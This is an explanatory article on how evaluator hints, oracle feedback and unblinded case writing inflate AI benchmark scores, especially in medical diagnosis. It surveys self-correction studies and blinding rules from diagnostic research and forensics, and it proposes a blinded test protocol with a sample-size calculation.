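In the condition with fresh tries, GPT-4 received the same question each time, with no feedback or record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the tries ran out. It still solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems with 15 tries, and 42% with 25. When there was no checker and the most common of 15 answers counted, it solved 6%. Both conditions allowed 15 answers, so the 22-point difference came from the checker's ability to recognise a right one.

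Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference. That is true of three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. The simple formula overestimates GPT-4's score at Game of 24. With 5% accuracy per try, it predicts 54% after 15 independent tries, almost twice the actual score, presumably because GPT-4 kept failing at the same puzzles.

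### Follow-ups that add information

Evaluators rarely just tell a model that its answer is wrong. A doctor disappointed with a diagnosis of "gastritis" is more likely to ask whether it explains the patient's potassium level. If the model's next answer is better, the improvement may come from the hint in that leading question.

Huang and colleagues found an example in earlier research on self-correction, where the feedback prompt was clearer about the task than the first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. In a replication with GPT-3.5, the share of words included rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after revision. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words at once,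 and revision lowered this to 75.1%. An evaluator can run the same check on a diagnostic test by moving everything the follow-up questions revealed into the first prompt and seeing whether the model still needs the follow-ups to reach the right answer.

A follow-up can also tell the model where it went wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model was putting four words in alphabetical order and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding these mistakes, but it correctly located the mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

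Tyen and colleagues then used the labels to help PaLM 2 correct itself. A program deleted the first mistake and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it finish the solution. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right with this method and when the model restarted from a random step instead.

| Task | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
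|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |

Telling the model where the mistake was roughly doubled the number of corrections in most tasks and more than tripled it for brackets, which had the longest solutions. The model could often do the step correctly once somebody had found the mistake. An evaluator who says "look at your fourth step again" is therefore giving a substantial hint, even without saying what the step should be. "Have you considered her skin?" is the same kind of hint for a diagnosis.

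### What newer models do without feedback

These experiments used models from 2023, which were poor at checking their own work. Models that reason at length before answering are better at it, though the improvement depends on the task.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in success rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. For example, if a model recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply, the blind spot would be 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For reasoning models it was small, and sometimes negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary training examples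 almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors without the word and 86.8% with it, about the same as with reasoning on. A word with no content can therefore prompt a correction that the model was already able to make. But every reply in this experiment contained an error, so "Wait" always came in the right place, as it would with oracle feedback. Tsui also inserted the word into the model's own reply, and it might have less effect coming from a user. The planted errors may also exaggerate the blind spot, because models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors when these were presented as somebody else's.

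Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to revise every answer, right or wrong, with no outside feedback. The models gained most on satisfiability problems, which involve setting each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true, and which are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. The models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one (2.1% of cases at most), so an evaluator who knew the solutions could have raised the scores very little by requesting revisions only to wrong answers.

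On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models could not check their answers as easily. Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which is enough to estimate what oracle feedback would have added. An evaluator who asked for a revision only after wrong answers would have kept all the improvements and avoided all the losses. The last column of the table assumes such an evaluator and adds the improvements to the first score.

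| Model | First answer (%) | After revising every answer (%) | If only wrong answers were revised (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 22.0 |
| Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points by revising on its own, too little to distinguish from chance. It would have gained 10.6 points with a single round of oracle feedback. For all five models, the evaluator's knowledge would have added 6 to 9 points beyond the gain from revision alone. Diagnosis is more like these questions than like a logical formula, because rereading the intake sheet can't confirm that a patient has Addison's disease.

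Some of the strongest evidence of self-correction comes from mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, then repeatedly check it, list the problems and revise it. The procedure accepted a proof only after it passed the model's own check five times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an independent evaluation without it, the same models scored 21.4% to 38.1% of the marks, even though each could choose the best of 32 attempts.

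If the model alone decides when to stop, Kambhampati's third premise no longer applies. But Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times and already had access to the problems, so the result is convincing only to the extent that knowledge of the solutions didn't affect the prompts or the choice of runs. A later test is less open to that doubt because it used a university competition held after Huang and Yang published their code. MathArena, an outside group, ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The procedure scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

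Models can now also solve research problems without any follow-up. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and the organisers did not verify how much people helped the systems. Participants did not have the answers, but a good mathematician can often recognise a flawed proof and ask for another, which is enough to satisfy Kambhampati's second premise.

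For the next round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves. They gave four systems the same ten new problems and 24 hours to return solutions, with no further interaction. For seven of the ten problems, expert referees found at least one solution acceptable with minor corrections at most. This is good evidence that current systems do not need a person to steer them. However, seven is in effect a best-of-four score, with the referees choosing, so no single system necessarily solved that many.

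### When the checker belongs to the system

Oracle feedback does not always inflate a score. If a model's users will have the same checker, a test without it would underestimate what they can achieve. A programmer, for example, can run code and pass the error messages back to the model. Huang and colleagues call the program that runs the code a perfect verifier when the task comes with tests that fully specify what the code should do. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Kambhampati recommends combining a model that proposes solutions with an outside program that checks them.

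The score then measures the model and the checker together. Stechly and colleagues' 36% on Game of 24 is a fair estimate of what GPT-4 can do with a calculator that rejects wrong answers, but not of what it can do alone. The checker must also work without the reference answer. A calculator can show that an expression doesn't make 24 without a known solution. But if a programming benchmark uses hidden tests that the user won't have, telling the model that it failed them is oracle feedback.

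Medicine also has ways to check an answer, but they are slow and can be expensive. A hormone test can show whether the woman's adrenal glands respond normally. A hospital could run it whether or not the doctor's suspicion was right, so an evaluator can give the model the result if it requests the test. Saying "no, try again" when the model answers "gastritis" is different, because nobody in the clinic could have known on the day of the visit that this answer was wrong.

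Limiting the number of submissions reduces the problem without removing it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested AI agents on hacking exercises that require finding a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and allowed three submissions per exercise. An agent has almost no chance of guessing a flag at random, so the retry arithmetic for four options doesn't apply. But some exercises also contain a dummy flag, and an agent that submits it learns from the rejection that it has to keep looking.

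### Counting the help

Help from someone who knows the answer is also useful for testing what a model could do with assistance. For example, a safety researcher may want to know how close a model is to completing a dangerous task. If every unaided attempt scores zero, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks one step or all of them. Testing it with help is more informative, provided the researcher records the help and reports the unaided score separately.

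Oracle feedback can also set an upper limit on how well a model would do without it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that a model that fails even with access to the correct answers will also fail without them. This reasoning holds when the feedback only determines whether the model tries again, because a correct first answer is always kept. It is less reliable for hints, which can confuse or mislead a model.

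Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions, provides measurements of both kinds. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, divided exercises into a series of smaller questions leading up to the flag and defined three scores:

- unguided performance, which is 1 if the model finds the flag without the smaller questions and 0 otherwise
- subtask-guided performance, which is 1 if it finds the flag after working through them
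- subtask performance, which is the fraction of all the questions it answers correctly.

The smaller questions are informed prompts, since the people who wrote them knew the solution. A model asked which file contains a weakness can infer that there is one and that it is in a single file. The final question is the same in both modes, so the difference between the first two scores measures how much the guidance helped.

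Guidance did little for the models of 2024, raising scores by an average of 1.25 points, or half an exercise, across all eight. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B from 7.5% to 15.0%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, so a guided score isn't necessarily an upper limit on the unguided one. Taking the best of three unguided attempts also raised GPT-4o's score to 17.5%, the same gain as guidance. The guided and unguided modes allowed different numbers of steps, which could have affected the comparison.

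Subtask performance gives partial credit, so it shows differences that the other scores don't. OpenAI's o1-preview found only 10.0% of the flags, with or without guidance, but had the highest subtask score of any model, at 46.8%.

When an evaluator improvises hints, some models may get more help than others. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) dealt with this by having people read each hint in context and judge whether it helped the model past a specific obstacle and whether it gave away more than necessary. One hint named an unfinished function and described exactly what it should return, which leaves a model much less to work out than a message saying only that the program is incomplete.

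In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed a more general measure called expert bits, which expresses an expert's help as an amount of information. An expert who picks one of *N* replies for the model to continue from supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, so choosing among eight replies supplies up to three bits, and doing so at each of ten steps supplies up to 30. Telling a model whether its answer is right supplies at most one bit each time.

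The total is most useful when compared with the number of bits needed to state the answer. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so an evaluator who supplies two bits could have given the whole answer. Picking one of the 50 diagnostic groups in HINDAUDIT would take log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits if all were equally likely. A few rounds of "try again" can therefore convey a large part of a diagnosis. The same few bits are a tiny fraction of the information in a long proof or a large program, so a model that succeeds at one after three corrections has still produced nearly all of it.

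But the number of bits does not measure how much the help mattered. Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro the flat-space equation before repeating the question about black holes. Choosing that warm-up problem from the perhaps 16 that a physicist might have tried would supply only four bits, yet it may have made the difference between a wrong answer and a rediscovery.

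## How do medicine and forensic science blind their own assessments?

Keeping the answer from evaluators removes the need to count their hints. Medical researchers have long done this in studies of scans and laboratory tests. Some teachers do it in case discussions, and some forensic laboratories do it when comparing fingerprints. Most of these practices keep the answer from the person who interprets the evidence, but few keep it from the person who selected and described the evidence.

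### The rule for diagnostic tests

To measure the accuracy of a new medical test, researchers compare its results with those of the best available method for telling whether a patient has the disease. They call the new test the index test and the established method the reference standard. In a 1975 study of blood clots in the leg, for example, the index test was Doppler ultrasound and the reference standard was venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye.

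Whoever reads the index test should not know the reference result, because an unclear ultrasound looks more like a clot to someone who knows that there is one. Likewise, whoever reads the reference test should not know the index result. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that a positive index test may lead readers to search the reference images more carefully for disease. They give the 1975 study as an example, since its report did not indicate that anyone had examined the venograms independently of the ultrasound. In either case, knowing the other test's result can make the two tests agree more often.

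Reviewers who assess studies of diagnostic accuracy often use *QUADAS-2*, a checklist from 2011. It asks whether the index test was interpreted without knowledge of the reference standard's result, and whether the reference standard was interpreted without knowledge of the index test's result. According to its background document, the risk of bias depends on how subjective the reading is and on which test comes first. If the researchers always perform and interpret the index test before the reference standard, reviewers can count the index test as blind. They may drop the question for an objective test, such as a machine measurement of sodium, which gives the same figure whatever the technician knows. The University of Bristol lists a successor, QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers who use it first define an ideal trial and then judge each estimate of accuracy separately.

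*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. One is whether the "performers or readers" of the index test had access to clinical information and reference results. Another covers what the people who assessed the reference standard knew. The list does not require blinding, as the EQUATOR Network's *13a. Information available to performers or readers of the index test* explains, but readers of a report need to know what information the testers had. Doctors who read scans in practice often know the patient's symptoms, and withholding them could make a test look worse than it is. A blind prompt to an AI model can likewise include clinical information while withholding the reference result.

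*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD for AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, notes that the added AI items make the list longer, which may discourage people from using it, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors. A reporting guideline can only reveal that a test was not blind, and only if researchers follow it. The first STARD list, from 2003, improved reports by an average of only 1.4 items.

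### Which roles the rule protects

When the index test is a language model, the model is the reader. It is blind in the sense of the QUADAS-2 question if the prompt doesn't name the diagnosis and the model has not seen the case in training. But a person writes the text that the model interprets, whereas a machine produced the signal in the study of leg clots, so the text can reflect hindsight even if the model is blinded.

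The word "performers" in the STARD item is more useful here. A sonographer who knows where the clot is can hold the probe there longer, and a doctor who knows that a patient has Addison's disease can put the darkened palms into the prompt and ask about them again. If writing prompts and asking follow-up questions count as performing the test, a full report would have to disclose what the case writer and the questioner knew. It still might not mention the hospital doctor who wrote the discharge summary that the case text was based on.

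The simulator has no counterpart in an ordinary study of a scan, because the patient's own body supplies the findings. The grader has only a partial counterpart. If the people who establish the reference diagnosis don't see the model's answer, they can't shift the diagnosis towards it. A diagnosis that a hospital made years earlier meets this condition automatically. But somebody must still decide whether "adrenal failure" counts as "Addison's disease", and that person needs to see both the answer and the reference diagnosis. A researcher can hide from this grader only which model or prompt produced the answer.

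### How much blinding changes the results

Two large studies estimated the effect of missing blinding by comparing published studies that had it with studies that lacked it. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The ratio is

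DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a DOR of 4 × 9 = 36. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) is the DOR in studies with a particular flaw divided by the DOR in studies without it, so a value above 1 means the flawed studies make tests look more accurate.

*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 218 evaluations of tests. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) examined 487 studies and used none of the meta-analyses from the earlier paper. The table shows both papers' relative diagnostic odds ratios (RDORs) for four flaws, with 95% confidence intervals.

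| Flaw in the study | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding absent or incomplete | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Known patients compared with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |

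An RDOR of 1.3 is a modest effect. If the test with 80% sensitivity kept its specificity of 90%, its apparent sensitivity would rise to about 84%, or to about 81% with an RDOR of 1.1. The confidence interval from Lijmer and colleagues corresponds to an apparent sensitivity between 80% (no change) and 88%, and the one from Rutjes and colleagues to between 76% and 86%.

The two estimates for blinding hardly conflict, since their intervals mostly overlap. The later study covers 269 more evaluations but has slightly wider intervals relative to its estimates, because Rutjes and colleagues used a statistical model that let the effect of each flaw differ from one medical test to another. The earlier model assumed that each flaw had the same effect on every test, which probably made its estimates look more certain than they were.

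The two studies also defined the flaw differently. Lijmer and colleagues report what happened when the person interpreting the reference test knew the index result. Rutjes and colleagues compared studies in which both readers were blind with studies in which one or neither was. Neither figure isolates what happens when the reader of the index test knows the reference result, which is the case that matters for evaluator hindsight.

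Rutjes and colleagues averaged over tests ranging from physical signs to laboratory measurements, which may also hide a larger effect on subjective tests. Only 84 of their 487 studies reported blinding both readers, and 216 did not report what the readers knew. Pavlou and colleagues add that the RDOR misses any bias that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If a test's sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% and its specificity fell from 90% to 80%, its DOR would still be 36. But this matters less when a reader knows the right answers, because that knowledge should raise both sensitivity and specificity.

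*Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), a review of the wider literature, found good evidence that clinical information changes how people read a test, but only limited evidence on the effect of knowing the other test's result. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) also found consistent evidence for the effect of clinical information. This effect is more relevant to language models, since a prompt about a patient consists almost entirely of clinical information.

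The choice of patients can matter more than blinding. Studies that collected their data after the tests were done had an RDOR of 1.6 (1.1–2.2) in the analysis by Rutjes and colleagues, who suggest that selecting patients properly from old records is hard. The background document for *QUADAS-2* describes a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis that appeared more sensitive in studies of patients with a confirmed diagnosis than in studies of patients with only a suspected one. A benchmark that includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis could inflate a model's score in the same way, even if every prompt were blind.

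### Teachers who do not know the diagnosis

In most case-based teaching at medical schools, the teacher has read the whole case and may steer students away from a wrong diagnosis. At clinicopathologic conferences, the sessions where Dawson and colleagues studied hindsight bias, the physician who reasoned through the case originally had not seen it beforehand. Massachusetts General Hospital introduced these conferences in 1910, but they have become less common, partly because they put pressure on the physician to find the right answer.

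Waliany, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach*, describe a return to this format at Stanford University. Between 2015 and 2018, 170 first- and second-year medical students took an optional course of six or seven one-hour sessions. Each session worked as follows:

1. Beforehand, a physician had compiled a real patient's records into slides, and two colleagues had edited them.
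2. A facilitator who knew the case revealed it in the order in which the patient's own doctor had encountered it, usually over several visits.
3. A second physician, the discussant, interpreted each new set of facts aloud, without knowing what came next.
4. The students, who did not know the diagnosis either, answered questions from both physicians.
5. After the discussant had recommended a treatment, the facilitator described what the patient's doctor had actually done.

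Twelve of the 15 physicians invited to be discussants agreed, and only one of the other three cited reluctance to work blind.

The evidence on what students gained is weaker. In 2016, Waliany and colleagues asked 29 students who took the course and 35 who did not to rate their own skills on 14 statements, before and after the course. First-year participants reported significantly more improvement than their classmates on three statements, and second-year participants did on one. Participants in both years gained more confidence that they understood how clinicians reason step by step towards a diagnosis.

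All four of these results only just passed the usual 0.05 threshold, with *p*-values between 0.040 and 0.049. Testing 14 statements in two year groups made 28 comparisons, and chance alone would produce 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 significant differences on average. Only seven first-year participants completed both surveys.

Waliany and colleagues did not measure whether students diagnosed patients more accurately. They also did not run the same course with a discussant who knew the diagnosis, so any benefit could have come from several extra hours of case discussion rather than from blinding. The course shows that physicians will reason through a case blind in front of an audience, but not how much their reasoning differs from that of a physician who knows the answer.

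In a test of AI, the model would take the place of the discussant and the students. The course also partly blinds the questioner's role, because the discussant questions the students without knowing the answer. Knowledge of the answer could still influence the facilitator's questions, the supply of new facts (the simulator's role) and the case text. Physicians with access to the finished record chose the "relevant" data from each visit for the slides. One case concerned an 82-year-old man whose combination of medicines had caused serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction. Someone who knew this would be unlikely to leave a medicine off the first slide. Revealing facts in their original order keeps later results off the early slides, but hindsight can still affect which earlier facts appear on them. Nobody scored the diagnoses, so there was no grader to blind.

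### Separating the writer of a vignette from the person who enters it

Researchers who test symptom checkers can similarly have one person write a vignette and another enter it into the app. Jungmann and colleagues did this with Ada, although one of the people who entered the textbook cases may have known the answers.

The person who enters a vignette into an app can influence the result. Suppose the app asks whether a patient craves salt, and the vignette does not mention it. A person who knows that the patient has Addison's disease may be tempted to answer yes, but without the diagnosis they can only answer no or "don't know". Because the person entering the vignette is then acting as the simulator as well as the questioner, withholding the diagnosis from them protects both roles from bias.

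Bean and colleagues went further in their study of chatbots, hiding the intended conditions from both the participants and the doctors who supplied the reference answers. This protects the grading standard from the case writers' intentions. In both studies, the case writers could still be biased because they had a diagnosis in mind.

### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner cannot remain blind throughout, because the job is to compare a trace from the crime scene with a suspect's print. Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first studies the trace alone and records which features are visible and how clear they are, then sees the suspect's print. The examiner also records any later change to the first judgement, so that others can see what the examiner concluded before and after the comparison.

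The procedure addresses the kind of error the FBI made in 2004, when it wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who has seen a suspect's clear print may start to find its features in a blurred trace, and then count those features as evidence of a match. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the psychologist Itiel Dror reports that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that finding.

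Dror argues that even information the examiner needs can cause bias if it comes too early. Examiners should therefore start with the evidence itself, not the suspect or a theory of the crime, and see the more objective and less biasing material first. For example, a detective should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness statements.

There is little direct evidence that the procedure changes examiners' conclusions. The FBI's change of policy after one error shows that the laboratory took circular reasoning seriously, but not how many errors the new policy prevents. Measuring that would take an experiment in which comparable examiners judged the same traces, some studying the trace before seeing the suspect's print and others with the print in view from the start. Fischhoff's experiments provide indirect support. People who tried to ignore an outcome they already knew largely failed,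 so a judgement recorded before learning the answer should be more trustworthy than one reconstructed later.

In a test of AI, the procedure suits the grader best. A grader who records a judgement of the reasoning before seeing the reference diagnosis can avoid outcome bias. A case writer could also benefit by finishing the text before learning the diagnosis. The questioner and the simulator remain open to bias unless they also work without the answer until the model has finished.

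The procedure also does not blind the person who decides which traces go to the examiner and which information is objective enough to come first. If that person knows whom the police suspect, their selection can favour a match even when the examiner records every judgement in the right order.

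## How would a blinded test of a model be run?

Organisers of an AI diagnosis test can choose patients and save their records before anyone knows the diagnosis, so that hindsight doesn't influence which evidence they select. The protocol below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately, but no published test appears to combine them all.

### The protocol in order

1. Choose patients by the complaint they arrive with, and save everything on record at a fixed time, such as the end of the first examination.
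2. Have writers who see only the saved record compose the prompts.
3. Before the first run, fix the wording, number and timing of any follow-up questions.
4. Where possible, answer the model's requests for test results from a source that lacks the diagnosis.
5. Save the model's replies, and have physicians who have not seen the reference diagnosis rate the reasoning.
6. Open the key and mark the final diagnoses right or wrong.

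The emergency-room test in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the first step. The researchers randomly chose 80 patients admitted to a Boston hospital over a two-week period. They gave the models the notes that staff had recorded at three points: when a triage nurse first saw the patient, when the emergency physician evaluated the patient, and when the patient reached a ward or intensive care. This meant no case writer could reword the notes to suit the final diagnosis.

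But the sample included only admitted patients. The real woman with Addison's disease, whom an emergency department sent home with a diagnosis of gastritis, would have entered such a sample only on her last visit. Choosing patients by complaint, such as every adult who arrives vomiting in a given month, would include her first visit too. The saved record should also include what the patient said at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues had no such record, so they could not separate hindsight from ordinary history-taking.

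Physicians who have not seen the model's answers then set the reference diagnosis. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* describes this arrangement in an intensive care unit in Shenzhen, where three specialists set the diagnoses without seeing any model's output, and the analysts did not learn which answers matched until the dataset was final. One person should keep the key and have no other role in the test.

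Nobody seems to have tried the second step with records saved at presentation. The prompt writers in Gilardi and colleagues' study did not know the diagnoses, but they worked from finished cases. The emergency-room test had no prompt writers. Pasting in the whole record is the simplest way to keep hindsight out of a prompt, and it is a fair test of a model built into a hospital's record system. It is less informative about how a model performs when a doctor types a short summary into a chatbot. If the test uses prompt writers, nobody who has seen the answer key should edit their text.

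As a follow-up rule, the evaluator might ask "What else could this be, and what would you test next?" once after every first answer, and score the second answer. The model would get the same question whether it had said "gastritis" or "Addison's disease", so the question would give no clue about which was right.

The safest source of test results is the patient's own record, but it has no results for tests that nobody ordered. Nori and colleagues found that a reply of "Not Available" can hint to the model that it is on the wrong track. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues avoided such gaps by offering five standard sets of laboratory tests, such as a blood count and a liver panel, and using only the 721 patients with results for all five. But such a short list omits the decisive test for many diseases, including the hormone test for Addison's disease. A simulator that invents results from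 the arrival record alone could offer that test, but it might return a normal result for a patient whose adrenal glands have failed and mislead a model that ordered the right test. The organisers may then have no good alternative to a simulator that has the diagnosis, but they could at least report those cases separately.

A language model can also rate the reasoning, and it is easier to blind than a person because a new session has no memory of a diagnosis that appeared in an earlier one. Giving it the key and telling it to ignore the diagnosis is riskier. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares models' estimates of how likely an event was before they learn what happened, after they learn it, and after they learn it and are told to set it aside. The same comparison would show whether a grading model can disregard the key. If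 its ratings when told to ignore the key still differed from its ratings before seeing it, the model should rate without the key.

### The missing experiment

This protocol produces only blind prompts, so it can't measure how much hindsight would have inflated the score. That would also require prompts for the same patients from equally skilled writers who know the diagnosis. A third set, from writers who believe a false diagnosis, would help explain any difference.

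Each saved record would go to three physicians with similar training. The organisers would tell one of them the true diagnosis, tell another a plausible false one, and tell the third nothing. All three would then describe the patient to a model, following the same instructions and word limit. Every physician would write equally often in each condition, so that differences in skill would largely cancel out, but never twice about the same patient. The model would read each description in a new session, and the graders would not know which condition each answer came from.

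Arkes and colleagues (1981) used a similar design with the case of the bartender with the swollen knee, but their physicians estimated probabilities instead of writing case descriptions. The new experiment would show whether the shift in judgement they found also affects what physicians write, and whether that changes a model's answer.

Physicians who see only the record could rank the diagnoses the patient might have. The person with the key would then use the highest-ranked incorrect one as the false diagnosis. For the woman with Addison's disease, that would probably be gastritis.

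| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: true diagnosis minus no diagnosis | Hindsight inflation |
| Accuracy: false diagnosis minus no diagnosis | The net effect of believing a wrong diagnosis |
| Accuracy: true diagnosis minus false diagnosis | The effect of which diagnosis the writer believed, when all of them believed one |
| Answers naming the false diagnosis: false diagnosis minus no diagnosis | Whether the writer's belief steers the model |

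Suppose the model is right on 65% of prompts from writers who know the true diagnosis and 55% of prompts from writers given no diagnosis, an inflation of 10 points. If it is right on only 45% of prompts from writers who believe the false diagnosis, the writers' beliefs are evidently steering it towards right or wrong answers. But if that figure is 62%, most of the gain must come from having some diagnosis in mind, perhaps because it makes a description shorter and better organised. A doctor who doesn't know the answer could get much the same benefit by settling on a working diagnosis before writing. An experiment without the false-diagnosis group could not distinguish these explanations.

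A false diagnosis will probably have a weaker effect than a true one, because fewer facts in the record fit it. Some writers may also doubt what the organisers told them, so each writer should state at the end which diagnosis seems most likely. The main analysis should still include everyone. Some of the writers who were told nothing will suspect Addison's disease from the record, but their prompts are still blind and belong in the comparison. Since the experiment deceives physicians about real patients' diagnoses, it should use only old records, and the organisers should reveal the deception afterwards.

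A cheap pilot could use the same language model as the writer in all three conditions. This would keep the writer's skill exactly equal across conditions, which is impossible with different physicians. The pilot would measure how much the model's case texts reveal the answer when the model is given it. That would be useful for benchmarks whose case texts were written by a model, but texts written by physicians might reveal more or less.

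### How many patients it would take

Each patient provides a pair of results, one from the informed prompt and one from the blind prompt. Pairs in which the model is right both times or wrong both times do not affect the estimated inflation. Let *p*₁ be the share of patients whom the model diagnoses correctly only from the informed prompt, and *p*₂ the share it diagnoses correctly only from the blind one. The inflation is *p*₁ − *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level with McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, the number of patients needed is about

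*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + 0.84 √(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If 20% of patients are solved only with the informed prompt and 10% only with the blind one, this gives

*n* = (1.074 + 0.452)² / 0.01 ≈ 233.

A sample of that size would include, on average, about 47 patients of the first kind and 23 of the second. By the formula, detecting an inflation of 5 points (15% against 10%) would take about 780 patients, and detecting one of 15 points (25% against 10%) would take about 120.

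These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but prompts by the same writer tend to resemble each other. A common correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts each writer contributes to a condition and ρ is the correlation between results from the same writer. With 13 prompts per writer and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.6, which raises the required sample from 233 patients to about 373. The correction is only a rough guide here because every writer works in all three conditions, so some of the similarity cancels out.

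With three prompts per patient, 373 patients require 1,119 prompts from about 29 physicians. At 15 minutes a prompt, that is about 280 hours of writing, or just under ten hours per physician. Running the model several times on each prompt takes much less work, but it is no substitute for adding patients and writers, since repeated runs often give the same answer.

### Checking the prompts for leaks

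Organisers can also check the prompts without running the model. In the three-condition experiment, a physician could read two prompts about the same patient, one by a writer who knew the diagnosis and one by a writer who didn't, and guess which was which. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so with 100 pairs the physician would need about 61 correct guesses to do significantly better than chance.

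An ordinary test has only blind prompts, so the check has to ask whether a prompt reveals more about the diagnosis than the record does. One could train two classifiers to predict the diagnosis, one from the saved record alone and one from the record and the prompt together, and compare them on new patients. If *q* is the probability a classifier gives to the true diagnosis, then

estimated leak = average log₂ *q*(record and prompt) − average log₂ *q*(record alone).

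This estimates, in bits, the conditional mutual information from the formal definition. In the earlier arithmetic on salt craving, the leak was 0.17 bits.

The estimate can be too high if the classifier handles long records badly, because even a blind summary would then help it by picking out the important facts. Where informed prompts exist for the same patients, the difference between the blind and informed estimates is more trustworthy. A classifier also needs a lot of data. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on 21,994 patients, but most tests have at most a few hundred, so a small test would have to rely on human readers. Searching the prompts for the name of the disease can't replace a classifier or human readers, because symptoms can identify the disease just as well.

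### What existing tests have blinded

One of the most carefully blinded tests of a model used no written patient cases. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find faults in statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight such predictors on data from a large trial and made 24 faulty copies, each with one flaw. In some copies, for example, a factor that raises the risk of death appeared to lower it. GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 predictors three times by entering data for made-up patients and reading the predictions.

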